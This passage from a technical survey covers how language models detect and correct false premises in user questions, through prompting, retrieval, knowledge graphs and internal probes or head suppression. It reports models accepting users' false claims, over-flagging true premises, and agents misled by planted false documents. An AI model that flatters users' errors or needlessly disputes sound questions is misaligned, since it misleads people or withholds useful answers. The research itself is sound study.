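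Checking the literal content of such questions therefore isn't enough. Wang and Blanco gave a specialised fact-checking model each question rewritten as a statement, along with human-selected evidence. It scored 75.7% on the search queries in (QA)², slightly better than GPT-4o did from the question alone. On CREPE's forum questions, it scored 54.4, well below GPT-4o's 62.6. The models differ in other ways, but these results are consistent with more of the false assumptions in forum questions lying outside the wording.

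The same question can also carry different assumptions depending on who asks it. A teacher might put the question about the Moon in a quiz while knowing when it is visible. In medicine, the asker's circumstances matter even more. A parent who asks how soon a newborn can drink water may believe that milk alone isn't enough, or may only be planning ahead. *Pregnant Questions* (Srikanth, Sarkar et al., 2023) collected 2,727 assumptions and implications from 500 questions about pregnancy and infant care, more than five per question. Giving these to question-answering systems made their answers more complete.

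Language models can suggest assumptions of this kind because they aren't limited to the words of the question, and prompts like Wang and Blanco's encourage them to guess the asker's intention. For the same reason, they can also invent beliefs the asker doesn't hold. The validity checks on PreWoMe and on Wang and Blanco's method can't show how often this happens, because researchers decided what each question assumed without consulting the person who asked it.

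## Asking the model about each premise separately

Once a system has a list of assumptions, the simplest way to check them is to ask the model that is about to answer. This idea goes back to the small pilot in which Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3 and four other models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. None of the models objected to the premise. OPT and MACAW said yes, BLOOM said that tigers' eggs are smaller, and Jurassic-1 said that they are the same size. But when asked "Do tigers lay eggs?", every model except MACAW said no, and Jurassic-1 explained that tigers give birth to live young. When asked which Chinese classic they liked best, *Faustus* or *Hamlet*, all five models accepted the description, though they denied that the works were Chinese classics when asked directly.

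If a model has learned a fact but doesn't apply it when answering a question, a developer can ask for the fact first, then include the model's reply in the prompt with the original question. This requires no external documents, further training or second model.

### From question to verdicts

For the tiger question, the full procedure works like this:

1. Extract the premises, "Tigers lay eggs" and "Chickens lay eggs".
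2. Put each premise to the model as its own question, in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the original question.
3. Record the verdicts, here "false" for tigers and "true" for chickens.
4. Ask the original question with the verdicts attached. If a premise is false, tell the model to correct it and answer on the corrected basis. If all are true, tell it to answer directly.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen used prompts of this kind. Their checker had to reply with one word, "true" or "false", and the final prompt presented the verdicts as settled. If a verdict was wrong, the prompt could therefore instruct the model to correct a true assumption. Checking each assumption separately would also take about seven calls to the model instead of one, given the number of assumptions Wang and Blanco's method typically extracts.

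The pilot is weak evidence. In both examples, the right answer to the direct question was no, so a model that answers no to any odd question would have passed. Asking whether chickens lay eggs would have helped rule this out.

### Telling the model to look for errors first

A developer can also skip the extraction and tell the model to check the question before answering it. *Enhancing Large Language Models Against Inductive Instructions with Dual-critique Prompting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions. In the one-step version, a single prompt tells the model to find any errors in the user's request, reject and correct them, and give a truthful reply. In the two-step version, the model first lists the errors and then answers using that list.

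The test used 150 false claims from a Chinese collection of rumours, which annotators had filtered to keep only claims about common knowledge. Each claim appeared as a direct question, a false-premise question and a writing task. One claim was that people should take the lift down or run to a higher floor during a fire in a tall building. The direct question asked whether they should, the false-premise question asked why they should, and the writing task asked for a text recommending it. GPT-4 graded the replies using evidence about each claim, and its truthfulness grades matched human grades 87% of the time.

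The table shows the percentage of truthful replies for the 120 claims that rest on a single false premise.

| Model | Prompt | Direct question | False-premise question | Writing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Standard | 92.6 | 59.5 | 22.5 |
| | One-step | 94.2 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| | Two-step | 96.7 | 85.8 | 71.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | Standard | 60.8 | 17.5 | 6.7 |
| | One-step | 92.5 | 68.3 | 51.7 |
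| | Two-step | 85.8 | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| ChatGLM2 | Standard | 70.1 | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| | One-step | 75.8 | 56.7 | 55.8 |
| | Two-step | 72.5 | 50.0 | 24.2 |
| BELLE-7B | Standard | 37.0 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| | One-step | 67.5 | 55.8 | 51.7 |
| | Two-step | 84.2 | 52.5 | 42.5 |

With the standard prompt, every model did best on direct questions and worst on writing tasks, although the claims were the same. The tiger pilot used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. This model often judged a claim correctly when asked directly but mishandled it in other tasks. It also got about two in five direct questions wrong, so the pilot probably overstated the model's knowledge.

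The one-step prompt raised all twelve scores. The two-step prompt did worse than the one-step prompt on eight of them, and the researchers warn that a mistake in the model's first analysis tends to carry over into its answer. Checking each premise separately has the same weakness.

Every request in this test contains a false claim, so the researchers checked for side effects with MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality scored out of 10. The one-step prompt lowered ChatGPT's score by 0.27 points and text-davinci-003's by 0.55. These drops are small, so the prompt probably didn't make the models reject ordinary requests wholesale, but they don't measure how often it led a model to dispute a true premise.

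### The cost to valid questions

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) measured in *FreshLLMs* how a premise check affects answers to valid questions. Their test set, FreshQA, includes false-premise questions such as "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" (he didn't play). They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 search results with each question, then added an instruction to check whether the premise was valid before answering. The table shows accuracy under strict grading, which gives no credit to a reply that contains any false statement.

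| Model | Premise check | False-premise questions | Valid questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 36.3% | 62.5% |
| | Yes | 59.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4 | No | 71.0% | 77.1% |
| | Yes | 77.4% | 74.2% |

The check cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on valid questions by more than half. Its overall accuracy fell by 21 points under both strict grading and a looser scheme that judged only the main answer, so the check made more main answers wrong, rather than just adding minor errors. GPT-4's accuracy on valid questions fell by only 3 points.

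A quarter of FreshQA's questions have false premises, compared with an estimated 13% in ordinary chatbot use. At 13%, the check would lower overall accuracy by about 28 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2 for GPT-4. For the check to leave accuracy unchanged, about 60% of questions would need to have false premises with GPT-3.5, and about 31% with GPT-4.

Some newer small models also object too readily when told to look for false premises. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) gave two models 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. Without special instructions, neither model explicitly disputed any of them. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, Llama-3.1-8B disputed 74% of the false-premise questions but also 57% of the sound ones, in one case claiming that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, isn't an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B disputed 76%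 and 78%, respectively. If 13% of questions had false premises, only about one in six of Llama's objections would be to a false-premise question, and Qwen's would be no more accurate than objections made at random.

### False premises inside routine tasks

More recent models usually correct a false premise when it comes in a short request on its own. *Knowing but Not Correcting* tested eight models on 300 such requests, including one to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008" (it launched in 2012). The researchers then added details to each request that people might include when using a model for work: a role or purpose, a format or length, and a phrase limiting what the reply should contain.

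DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the Tesla date in the bare request. But when the user asked for formal LaTeX prose for a literature review, covering only what they had outlined, the model wrote about the car's "public debut" in 2008.

| Model | Bare requests corrected | Of those, accepted in at least one wrapped version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
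| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

The last column overstates how often a single request would fail, because each premise had up to ten wrapped versions and counted as a failure if the model failed on any of them. A separate test measured the share of replies that accepted the premise outright. For wrapped requests, that share was 60% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 30% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

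The effect depended heavily on the type of wrapping. Averaged over six models, adding only a role or purpose raised acceptance by 0.4 percentage points. A length limit raised it by 9 points, a mild request to leave out extra material by 10, and everything together by 33. In another test, with a prompt to state the claim as fact without caveats, GPT-5.1 accepted 90% of the premises and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 97%. Users who write such a prompt have more or less asked not to be corrected, so these results are weaker evidence about routine tasks than the others.

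The researchers tested remedies on 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected in bare requests but accepted in wrapped ones. With a fact-checking instruction added to the system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model, Qwen corrected 20.5% of them. The instruction didn't help Llama-3.1-8B, which corrected 39.6% without it and 38.1% with it. Steering the models' internal activations towards correction raised the rates to 58.2% for Qwen and 53.7% for Llama, but lowered Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 78% to 61%. Another method, which amplifies the model's internal representation of the suspect words, reached only 32.8% on Qwen but didn't lower its MMLU-Pro score. These comparisons don't show whether any of the remedies led the models to dispute true premises.

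In this experiment, the fact-checking instruction competed with the wrapping in the same prompt. A separate check might avoid that conflict, because the checker would receive only "Tesla's Model S first launched in 2008", without the instructions about LaTeX or leaving things out. The study's remedies don't include such a check. The model would still receive the wrapping when it wrote the final answer and might omit the correction, so it might be better for the app to display the correction next to the text the user asked for.

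### How the wording of the check changes the verdict

Asking a model to judge extracted assumptions one by one can improve detection even without documents, as it did in two of Wang and Blanco's three tests of GPT-4o. But the model's judgments depend heavily on the wording of the check.

Models usually rate a whole question as sound, even when it contains a false premise. On CREPE, Wagner found that Qwen2.5-7B's average soundness score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with false premises. The same model usually rejects extracted premises, whether they are true or false. Without documents, it rejected 92% of the false premises that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen took from Syn-(QA)², but also 74% of the true ones. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so comparing them doesn't show why the model's bias reversed.

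This may be partly because models tend to agree with whatever the prompt suggests. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen also tested asking the model whether the question contained any false assumptions, so that a yes flagged a problem. This method was among the best at catching false premises, but it was also among the worst at not flagging true ones. A tendency to say yes would explain both this result and the high soundness scores.

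A tendency to agree wouldn't explain why models reject extracted premises, since "true" would be the agreeable answer. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found that checkers often reject what they can't verify. Their prompt offered only "true" and "false", so a model that didn't recognise an obscure fact had no way to say so. Researchers could test these explanations by giving one model the same true and false premises under each wording.

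Until someone does, a developer should test any wording on both true and false premises before relying on it. One option is to ask both "Is it true that tigers lay eggs?" and "Is it false that tigers lay eggs?" If the model answers yes to both, the replies show only a tendency to agree, and the system should disregard them. The check could also allow "can't tell" as a verdict, in which case the model would be instructed to answer the user's question without challenging the premise. This should reduce needless corrections, although some false premises would get through.

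Another option is to ask for the same verdict several times and take a majority vote, but this only helps if the model is right more often than wrong. If each verdict has a 70% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 26% of the true premises from Syn-(QA)². If every true premise had a 26% chance of being accepted each time, a majority of five would accept only 11% of them, so voting would lead the model to flag even more true premises as false. If the model instead gave the same verdict on a premise every time, voting would change nothing.

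In the audit of Apple's on-device model, repeated sampling prevented most confident fabrications, but it also withheld most answers to ordinary factual questions. The method compared the model's answers to the whole question rather than its judgments about a premise.

### Errors the model shares with the user

Rewording the check can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. MACAW generated the claim that tigers lay eggs, so its check would have accepted that premise, and the final prompt would have described the question as sound. The wrong answer would then have come with a false assurance that the system had checked it.

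Models probably share many of their users' errors, because many of these errors are popular misconceptions that also appear in the text models learn from. A vote among several copies of the same model wouldn't catch these errors, because the copies would all have learned the same mistake.

Even when a model rightly objects, it may get the correction wrong. Wagner checked the replies to false-premise questions by automatically comparing them with CREPE's reference corrections. When told to challenge false assumptions, Llama-3.1-8B gave a matching correction for 47% of these questions and Qwen2.5-7B for 61%. These figures may be somewhat low, because the comparison can miss a correct reply that is worded differently.

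Facts can also change after a model's training ends. When Vu and colleagues wrote FreshQA, the question "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise, but it would become valid if he married again. A model trained before such a wedding would still reject the premise, and asking it again wouldn't reveal that its information was out of date. Catching such errors requires a source outside the model.

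## Checking premises against retrieved sources

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model an outside source of facts by searching a set of documents, or the web, and adding the results to the prompt. To correct a false premise, the system has to find the right page and detect that it conflicts with the question, and the model has to act on that conflict when it writes the answer.

### Searching for the question or for the premise

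Most retrieval systems look for passages that resemble the user's question, which probably contain the answer if the question is sound. If the question contains an error, however, the most similar passages may repeat it. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) gives the example "What are the health benefits of eating glass?" Pages that match these words may include satire and old myths, which a model could mistake for evidence that eating glass is healthy. A page about injuries from swallowed glass would be more useful but shares fewer words with the question.

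Searching for the premise means looking for evidence about whether it is true. For "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", a system could search for "Who founded Google?", which leaves out the doubtful name and so doesn't favour pages about Zuckerberg. It could also search for evidence that the premise is wrong.

Ravishankara's system searches for evidence against its own first answer. It retrieves passages for the question, drafts an answer, and then has a model write queries meant to turn up contradictions. A small classifier compares each passage these queries retrieve with the draft. If it gives any passage at least a 50% probability of contradicting the draft, the model rewrites the answer.

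The test used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, though not all of them have false premises. GPT-4o answered about 80% correctly with Ravishankara's system and 71% to 74% with two others that check retrieved evidence but don't look for counter-evidence. All three worked from saved search results and could search at most twice per question. In one comparison, Ravishankara's system got 124 questions right that one of the others got wrong, but it also got 60 wrong that the other got right. Only Ravishankara's system had a contradiction classifier, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the counter-evidence search.

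A fact-check can also repeat the question's error. Singh (2024), in *Overcoming False Premises Using Abductive Reasoning in Question Answering with LLMs*, tried to avoid this by hiding the question from the model. The model was given the search results and a draft answer, inferred which question they would fit, and compared that question with the user's. The method made answers more accurate but didn't reliably detect false premises.

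### When the evidence is there and the model ignores it

Even good search results may not help a model detect a false premise. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 questions written from recent Wikipedia articles and the pages they cite. A program inserted an error, such as a wrong surname or date, into 200 of the questions. Each model received five documents and could reply "False premise question" or "I don't know".

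The search ranked relevant documents near the top almost as well for false-premise questions as for valid questions that rest on one fact, scoring 59 against 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the percentage of correct replies without and with documents.

| Model | False-premise questions | Valid one-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0 → 50.5 | 39.4 → 83.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0 → 35.0 | 12.9 → 81.0 |
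| gpt-oss-120b | 11.5 → 14.5 | 15.4 → 80.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.0 → 2.8 | 28.3 → 82.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2 → 5.0 | 13.1 → 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 → 22.8 | 10.9 → 78.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 31.0 → 20.5 | 7.7 → 73.5 |

Providing documents raised every model's accuracy on valid questions to between 73% and 84%, but only the two GPT-5 models became much better at spotting false premises. Without documents, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Scout scored well on false-premise questions because they tended to say that any question had a false premise.

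Some of the failures may be mild, since a model would get no credit for treating a wrong surname as a slip and answering about the right person, or for replying "I don't know". But GPT-4.1 used the documents to answer valid questions and almost never used them to challenge a false premise. This suggests that a system should compare the evidence with the premise in a separate step and give the model the result.

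### Checking a premise against a knowledge graph

Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, built such a step using a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples. It works like this for one of their examples, "Is 'The Dark Knight' the recipient of the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards?":

1. GPT-4o-mini turns the question into a logical form, a relation between two entities. Here it is *is a recipient of* (The Dark Knight, 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards).
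2. A retriever looks for the facts in the graph that are closest to the logical form. It returns ⟨The Dark Knight, award received, 81st Academy Awards⟩.
3. GPT-4o-mini reads the retrieved fact and the logical form and decides whether the question contains a false premise. It may answer only "yes" or "no".
4. If it says yes, the program adds "Note: This question contains a false premise" to the original question and sends both to the model that writes the answer.

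The researchers compared three retrievers. The first picks the single fact whose embedding (numerical representation) is most similar to that of the logical form. The second, G-retriever, picks a small connected group of relevant facts. The third, labeled GraphRAG/ToG, has a language model score how helpful the candidates are.

The test items came from three sets: KG-FPQ questions about art, CREAK statements that take some common sense to judge, and FEVER claims, which were checked against Wikipedia text. In each cell, the first figure is the share of false items the system caught and the second is the share of true items it wrongly flagged.

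| Test | Retriever | Original wording | Logical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-FPQ | None | 44% / 27% | – |
| | Most similar fact | 33% / 20% | 60% / 13% |
| | G-retriever | 89% / 13% | 94% / 1% |
| | GraphRAG/ToG | 9% / 7% | 9% / 7% |
| CREAK | None | 73% / 10% | – |
| | Most similar fact | 62% / 13% | 88% / 7% |
| | G-retriever | 25% / 7% | 93% / 16% |
| | GraphRAG/ToG | 90% / 9% | 93% / 9% |
| FEVER | None | 19% / 2% | – |
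| | Most similar text | 96% / 39% | 94% / 16% |

With the original wording, retrieving the most similar fact caught fewer false items on KG-FPQ and CREAK than using no retrieval. The logical form helped in most cases, both in the search and in the judging step. On KG-FPQ, using it only for the search raised the share of false premises caught from 33% to 38%, and using it for judging as well raised the share to 60%. A bare relation is probably easier to compare with a triple than a full question is.

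The KG-FPQ percentages are consistent with a test of about 90 questions with false premises and 15 with true ones, so one true-premise question changes the false-alarm rate by nearly 7 points. G-retriever's 1% false-alarm rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of 15 questions, and its reported accuracy would imply no false alarms. G-retriever with the logical form also had a much higher false-alarm rate after GPT-4o-mini rewrote 105 of the questions to be longer and more natural. It caught 98% of the false premises but flagged 53% of the true ones. If 13% of questions had false premises, only about one in five of its warnings would be correct.

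### Does the warning improve the final answer?

Qin and colleagues then measured how often models gave the right final answer on KG-FPQ. The table compares their note against no help, a general warning that the question may contain a false premise, and the retrieved facts without a verdict.

| Model | No help | General warning | Facts only | Verdict in a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.8% | 92.4% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
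| GPT-3.5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.6% | 86.7% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 86.7% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 89.5% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 91.4% |

The note did at least as well as every alternative. Facts alone lowered the accuracy of three models, which fits Do and colleagues' finding that models don't reliably draw the right conclusion from evidence.

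But the gains over no help are mostly small. The scores are all consistent with a test of 105 questions, which would mean that five of the six models gained between one and three correct answers. The test's actual size is unclear, though, because a separate breakdown lists 427 extra correct answers for GPT-4o-mini, which would require a much larger test. A high score is also easy to get, because the right answer to every false question is "no". A program that always said "no" would score 86%, more than GPT-4o-mini did without help.

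These are yes-or-no questions, which ask about the false claim instead of presupposing it, and most models find them easier. CREAK and FEVER consist of statements and claims, so none of the three tests shows whether the method can find a premise that a question takes for granted. For a yes-or-no question, the note is also almost the same as the answer. But if someone asks when Zuckerberg started Google, a note that the question has a false premise still leaves the model to work out which premise is wrong and who founded Google.

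The source of the questions also makes them easier to check. KG-FPQ's questions come from a knowledge graph, and Qin and colleagues checked them against one, so the entities and relations match the database well. Questions from forums are harder to express as a single relation, and the relevant fact, such as how weak cement blocks are, may not be in any graph.

### Searching the web claim by claim

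Text covers more subjects than a knowledge graph, but a single search may miss the false part of a long question. In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) therefore had GPT-4 split each query into separate claims and write a search for each. A program ran the searches on Google and collected extracts from the top five results. The answering model received a summary of these extracts along with the query.

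The premise to check in "How far should you live from 5G towers in order to avoid radiation?" is that the towers emit harmful radiation. A search for safe distances could easily miss it.

The researchers tested the method on ECHOMIST, their collection of queries built on harmful misinformation in circulation. They found 216 false claims in chatbot conversations and on social media and checked each one against reliable sources. Without help, GPT-4 reinforced the misinformation in 37% of its replies, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 57%. Llama often had the relevant knowledge, since it judged 82% of the claims correctly when asked about them directly in a separate multiple-choice test.

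The comparison method, Self-Alert, involved no search. The model first checked the query for misinformation and, if it flagged any, received a warning before answering. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4 improved by 15.7% with search and 13.4% with Self-Alert, so several web searches helped a strong model only slightly more than this check. Search was less effective than Self-Alert at reducing the worst replies, which reinforced the false claim. The researchers suggest that some search results were irrelevant or conflicted with what GPT-4 had learned. Llama-3.1-8B gained more from search than from Self-Alert, as expected for a model that has less knowledge.

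Neither method solved the problem. More than half of the replies still got one of the two lowest grades on a five-point scale, meaning they reinforced the false claim or failed to correct it properly. To check for side effects, the researchers also wrote queries that presupposed true versions of the claims. They judged that both methods performed reasonably on these.

Search should help most with new misinformation. When asked about false claims that first appeared in 2025, after most of the models' training had ended, most models reinforced the claim more than 70% of the time.

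### "Not found" doesn't mean "false"

Guo and colleagues gave the answering model a summary of the evidence. A system can be more explicit by labelling each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence, as FEVER does. The third label prevents the common error of treating a failure to find support as proof that a claim is false.

*The Dark Knight* example contains this error. The system retrieved the fact that the film had won an award at the 81st Academy Awards and concluded that it hadn't won one at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards. The conclusion was right, but the evidence didn't support it, because a film can win both. The film did win at the 15th Screen Actors Guild Awards, a year earlier. Suppose someone asks which award its stunt performers won there, and the search again finds only the Academy Awards. These invented replies show the difference a third label makes:

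| Labels available | Label chosen | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| True, false | False | The model replies, "The film didn't win a Screen Actors Guild Award that year." |
| Supported, contradicted, not found | Not found | The system searches for the list of winners, finds the film, and the model replies, "They won the award for best stunt ensemble." |

If the second search also fails, the model can answer from what it learned in training and mention that it couldn't confirm the award. It shouldn't tell the user that the premise is false.

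Whether a different fact contradicts a claim depends on whether the relation allows more than one value. A person has only one place of death, so a record that John Lennon died in New York contradicts the claim that he died in Liverpool. A film can win many awards, so a record of one award doesn't contradict the claim that it won another. A missing entry is evidence against a claim only when the source is complete, as an official list of winners should be.

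The FEVER results are consistent with this error. GPT-4o-mini flagged 2% of true claims without retrieval and 39% with retrieved text and the original wording. The prompt told the model to answer only "yes" or "no", so it couldn't report that the text was relevant but inconclusive. Adding more text doesn't reliably fix this, since Wang and colleagues found that extra passages sometimes made checkers accept fewer true premises.

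*FALCA* (2026) is a system for research agents, which are models that carry out long series of searches. One agent proposes an answer and another tries to refute it. *FALCA* instructs the second agent to look for refuting evidence first, but also to separate a firm contradiction from ambiguous or missing evidence. The agent must open authoritative pages before it rejects anything, because the short extracts in search results aren't enough. *FALCA* mainly checks proposed answers, though its instructions also cover wrong assumptions behind them.

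With the third label, "not found", a false premise that no source mentions, such as the one about Mars's stock symbol, would go uncorrected. For ordinary questions this is probably better than mistakenly correcting a true premise, because most premises are true. In medicine, where acting on a false premise can do serious harm, the system should at least tell the user that it couldn't confirm the premise.

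### Live search, outdated pages and false pages

Commercial chatbots that can search the web still accept many false premises. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked each chatbot 100 news questions designed to mislead it. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting false premises, accepted 20% of them, and GPT-5 accepted 64%. The study describes chatbots that took the user's version of events as fact and then searched for information that fitted it. Ravishankara describes the same bias, but here the model also chose the searches.

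A false document can mislead a system even when the question is sound. *DRNOISE* (2026) left the tasks and accurate records unchanged and added one plausible document that stated a wrong answer. Research agents sometimes gave that answer on tasks they had solved without the document. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents, including Gemini Deep Research, with 5,933 misleading documents written to look credible. Checks before and after the research made the agents less likely to adopt the false conclusions, but they sometimes still did.

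Irrelevant documents seem less dangerous. When the search in Do and colleagues' test didn't find all the necessary documents, GPT-5 declined to answer 26.5% of the questions, up from 1.8%, while its share of wrong answers rose only from 15.5% to 18.1%. It is easier for a model to detect that a page doesn't address the question than that a relevant page is wrong.

Under Ravishankara's rule, a single contradicting passage is enough to overturn an answer, so one false page could make the model "correct" a true premise. Requiring independent sources to agree would reduce that risk, but many sites copy from one another, and a popular myth may appear on more pages than its correction.

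Pages can also disagree because the facts have changed. A page from before a person's wedding and one from after it may both have been accurate when written. Do and colleagues gave their models each document's publication date and the current date, so the models could prefer the newer page. A saved copy of a knowledge graph can also become outdated, so its date needs checking too. If reliable and current sources still disagree, neither "supported" nor "contradicted" is accurate, and the reply should describe the disagreement.

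### Cost and delay

Checking premises against a local knowledge graph can be fast. Qin and colleagues' method added an average of 0.6 seconds per question with Llama-3.1-8B, not counting retrieval. A method that changes how the model chooses each word added 10.6 seconds.

Web searches cost more, especially when a system runs one per claim. If 13% of questions have a false premise, a system that searched once for every assumption Wang and Blanco's method extracts would run about 36 searches for each false-premise question it received. Running the searches at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. Ravishankara's system needs further model calls to draft an answer, write the opposing queries and, for about a quarter of the test questions, revise the draft.

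Searching only when the model seems unsure could save money, but it would miss any popular misconceptions the model is confident about. Those are among the errors for which an outside source is most useful.

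## Detecting and acting on false premises inside the model

The checks described so far work with text, such as a list of premises or a search result. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can also examine the numbers it computes while processing a question. Models often fail to apply facts they have stored. If a conflict with those facts produces a recognizable pattern in the numbers, a program could detect it before the model writes anything. Researchers have looked for such patterns and also tried to change models' answers by altering their internal computations.

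### Hidden states, attention heads and probes

A language model splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that represents what the model has computed about the token so far. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, for example from "Zuckerberg" to "Google" in "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, using many small units called neurons.

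To build a probe, researchers run the model on questions they have already labelled, save a hidden state from each, and fit a small classifier that predicts the labels. The model's own weights stay the same. Researchers usually evaluate the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random false-premise question a higher score than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

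The simplest kind of probe uses a difference of means:

v = average hidden state for false-premise questions − average hidden state for sound questions

score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Here h is the hidden state of a new question, h · v is the result of multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the products, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 6) for false-premise questions and (1, 2) for sound ones. Then v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the two averages score 7.2 and 2.2. A new question with the hidden state (3, 5) scores 5.8, which is above the midpoint of 4.7, so the probe flags it.

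### FAITH: suppressing a few attention heads

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, traced accommodation to a small number of attention heads. They took facts that a model got right when asked directly, changed one item in each, and put the false version into a question. One question assumed that Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, although he won the 1921 prize. Llama-2 13B's accuracy on questions about films fell from 100% when asked directly to 24.3% when the question contained the false item.

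Their method, FAITH, finds the heads responsible and suppresses them:

1. Give the model the false-premise question, followed by a sentence in which it must fill in the true fact. Record the score it gives the correct item.
2. Replace the false item with a placeholder, such as "XX" for the year, and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original question again, but give one head its saved output from step 2 and hold all the others at their original values. The head's influence is the resulting change in the score.
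4. Repeat this for every head and many questions. For each question, keep the heads whose influence reaches a set threshold, then rank heads by how often they qualify.
5. When the model answers, set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero at the tokens of the false item.

A head has a large influence if the correct item scores higher once the head stops passing on information about the false one. The most influential heads were in the first half of the model's layers and mostly attended to nearby words. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these heads process the false item without connecting it to the question's subject.

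The table shows average accuracy over four question templates. The three alternative methods change a model's internal activations or how it chooses words.

| Model | Questions | Heads suppressed | No change | Best alternative | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 23.2% | 38.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | Films | 5 | 46.5% | 51.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2 13B | Prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 23.6% | 24.3% |
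| Llama-2 13B | Films | 15 | 24.3% | 37.5% | 59.0% |

Suppressing about 1% of the heads or fewer raised accuracy by 20 to 35 points. Suppressing randomly chosen heads didn't help. In the 7B model, heads found with the prize questions worked almost as well on film questions as heads found with film questions. In the 13B model, results ranged from 38% to 63%, depending on which template the researchers used to find the heads.

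FAITH has a practical problem because step 5 requires knowing which words in the question are false. A system that knows this has already detected the false premise and could just tell the model. The original tests included only false-premise questions, so they couldn't show whether FAITH harms answers to sound questions. Wang and colleagues addressed this gap in 2026 by re-testing the published heads. The original tests also counted an answer as correct if it contained the true item, even if it didn't tell the user about the mistake. The Llama-2 models date from 2023, so current models may not have heads that behave this way.

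### Similar experiments on newer models

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) intervened on neurons rather than heads in six models, including Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They collected right and wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions and trained a classifier to use the neurons' activity to tell them apart. The training favoured using as few neurons as possible, and the classifier needed fewer than 0.1% of them. They then multiplied the activity of the neurons linked to wrong answers by a factor between 0 and 3.

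On FalseQA, the models generally accepted more false premises as the factor rose, though some accepted fewer at certain intermediate settings. Unlike FAITH, this method doesn't require knowing which words are false.

The same neurons also affected whether models followed misleading text, gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and complied with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general. Suppressing them might therefore make a model challenge users more often, even when they are right. The FalseQA results can't rule this out because they measure only how often models accepted false premises.

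*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) measured how strongly the last token of a prompt attends to a claim in the prompt. When the claim was false, this attention was higher on questions the models answered wrongly than on those they answered correctly, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one model. The researchers also tested suppressing attention to the claim. They used 50 questions to choose how strongly to suppress it, based on average accuracy across factual and false claims, which guards against choosing a setting that makes the model reject every claim.

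### Probes for unanswerable questions

Before researchers applied probes to false premises, they studied the related problem of questions that an accompanying passage doesn't answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues trained probes on 800 examples per dataset, using the last layer's hidden state for the first token of the model's reply. The models they used, Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, are now old.

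The probes recognised unanswerable questions much better than the models' replies did. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, Flan-UL2's replies had an F1 score of 46 for recognising unanswerable questions, while the probe had 90. Mentioning in the prompt that the question might be unanswerable raised the replies' score to 92, but it also lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the models and datasets. A probe used only for detection would not cause that drop.

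Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used differences of means instead of trained classifiers. They computed one direction for each combination of layer and token position they considered. They then added each direction to the model's hidden states and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". They tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four datasets.

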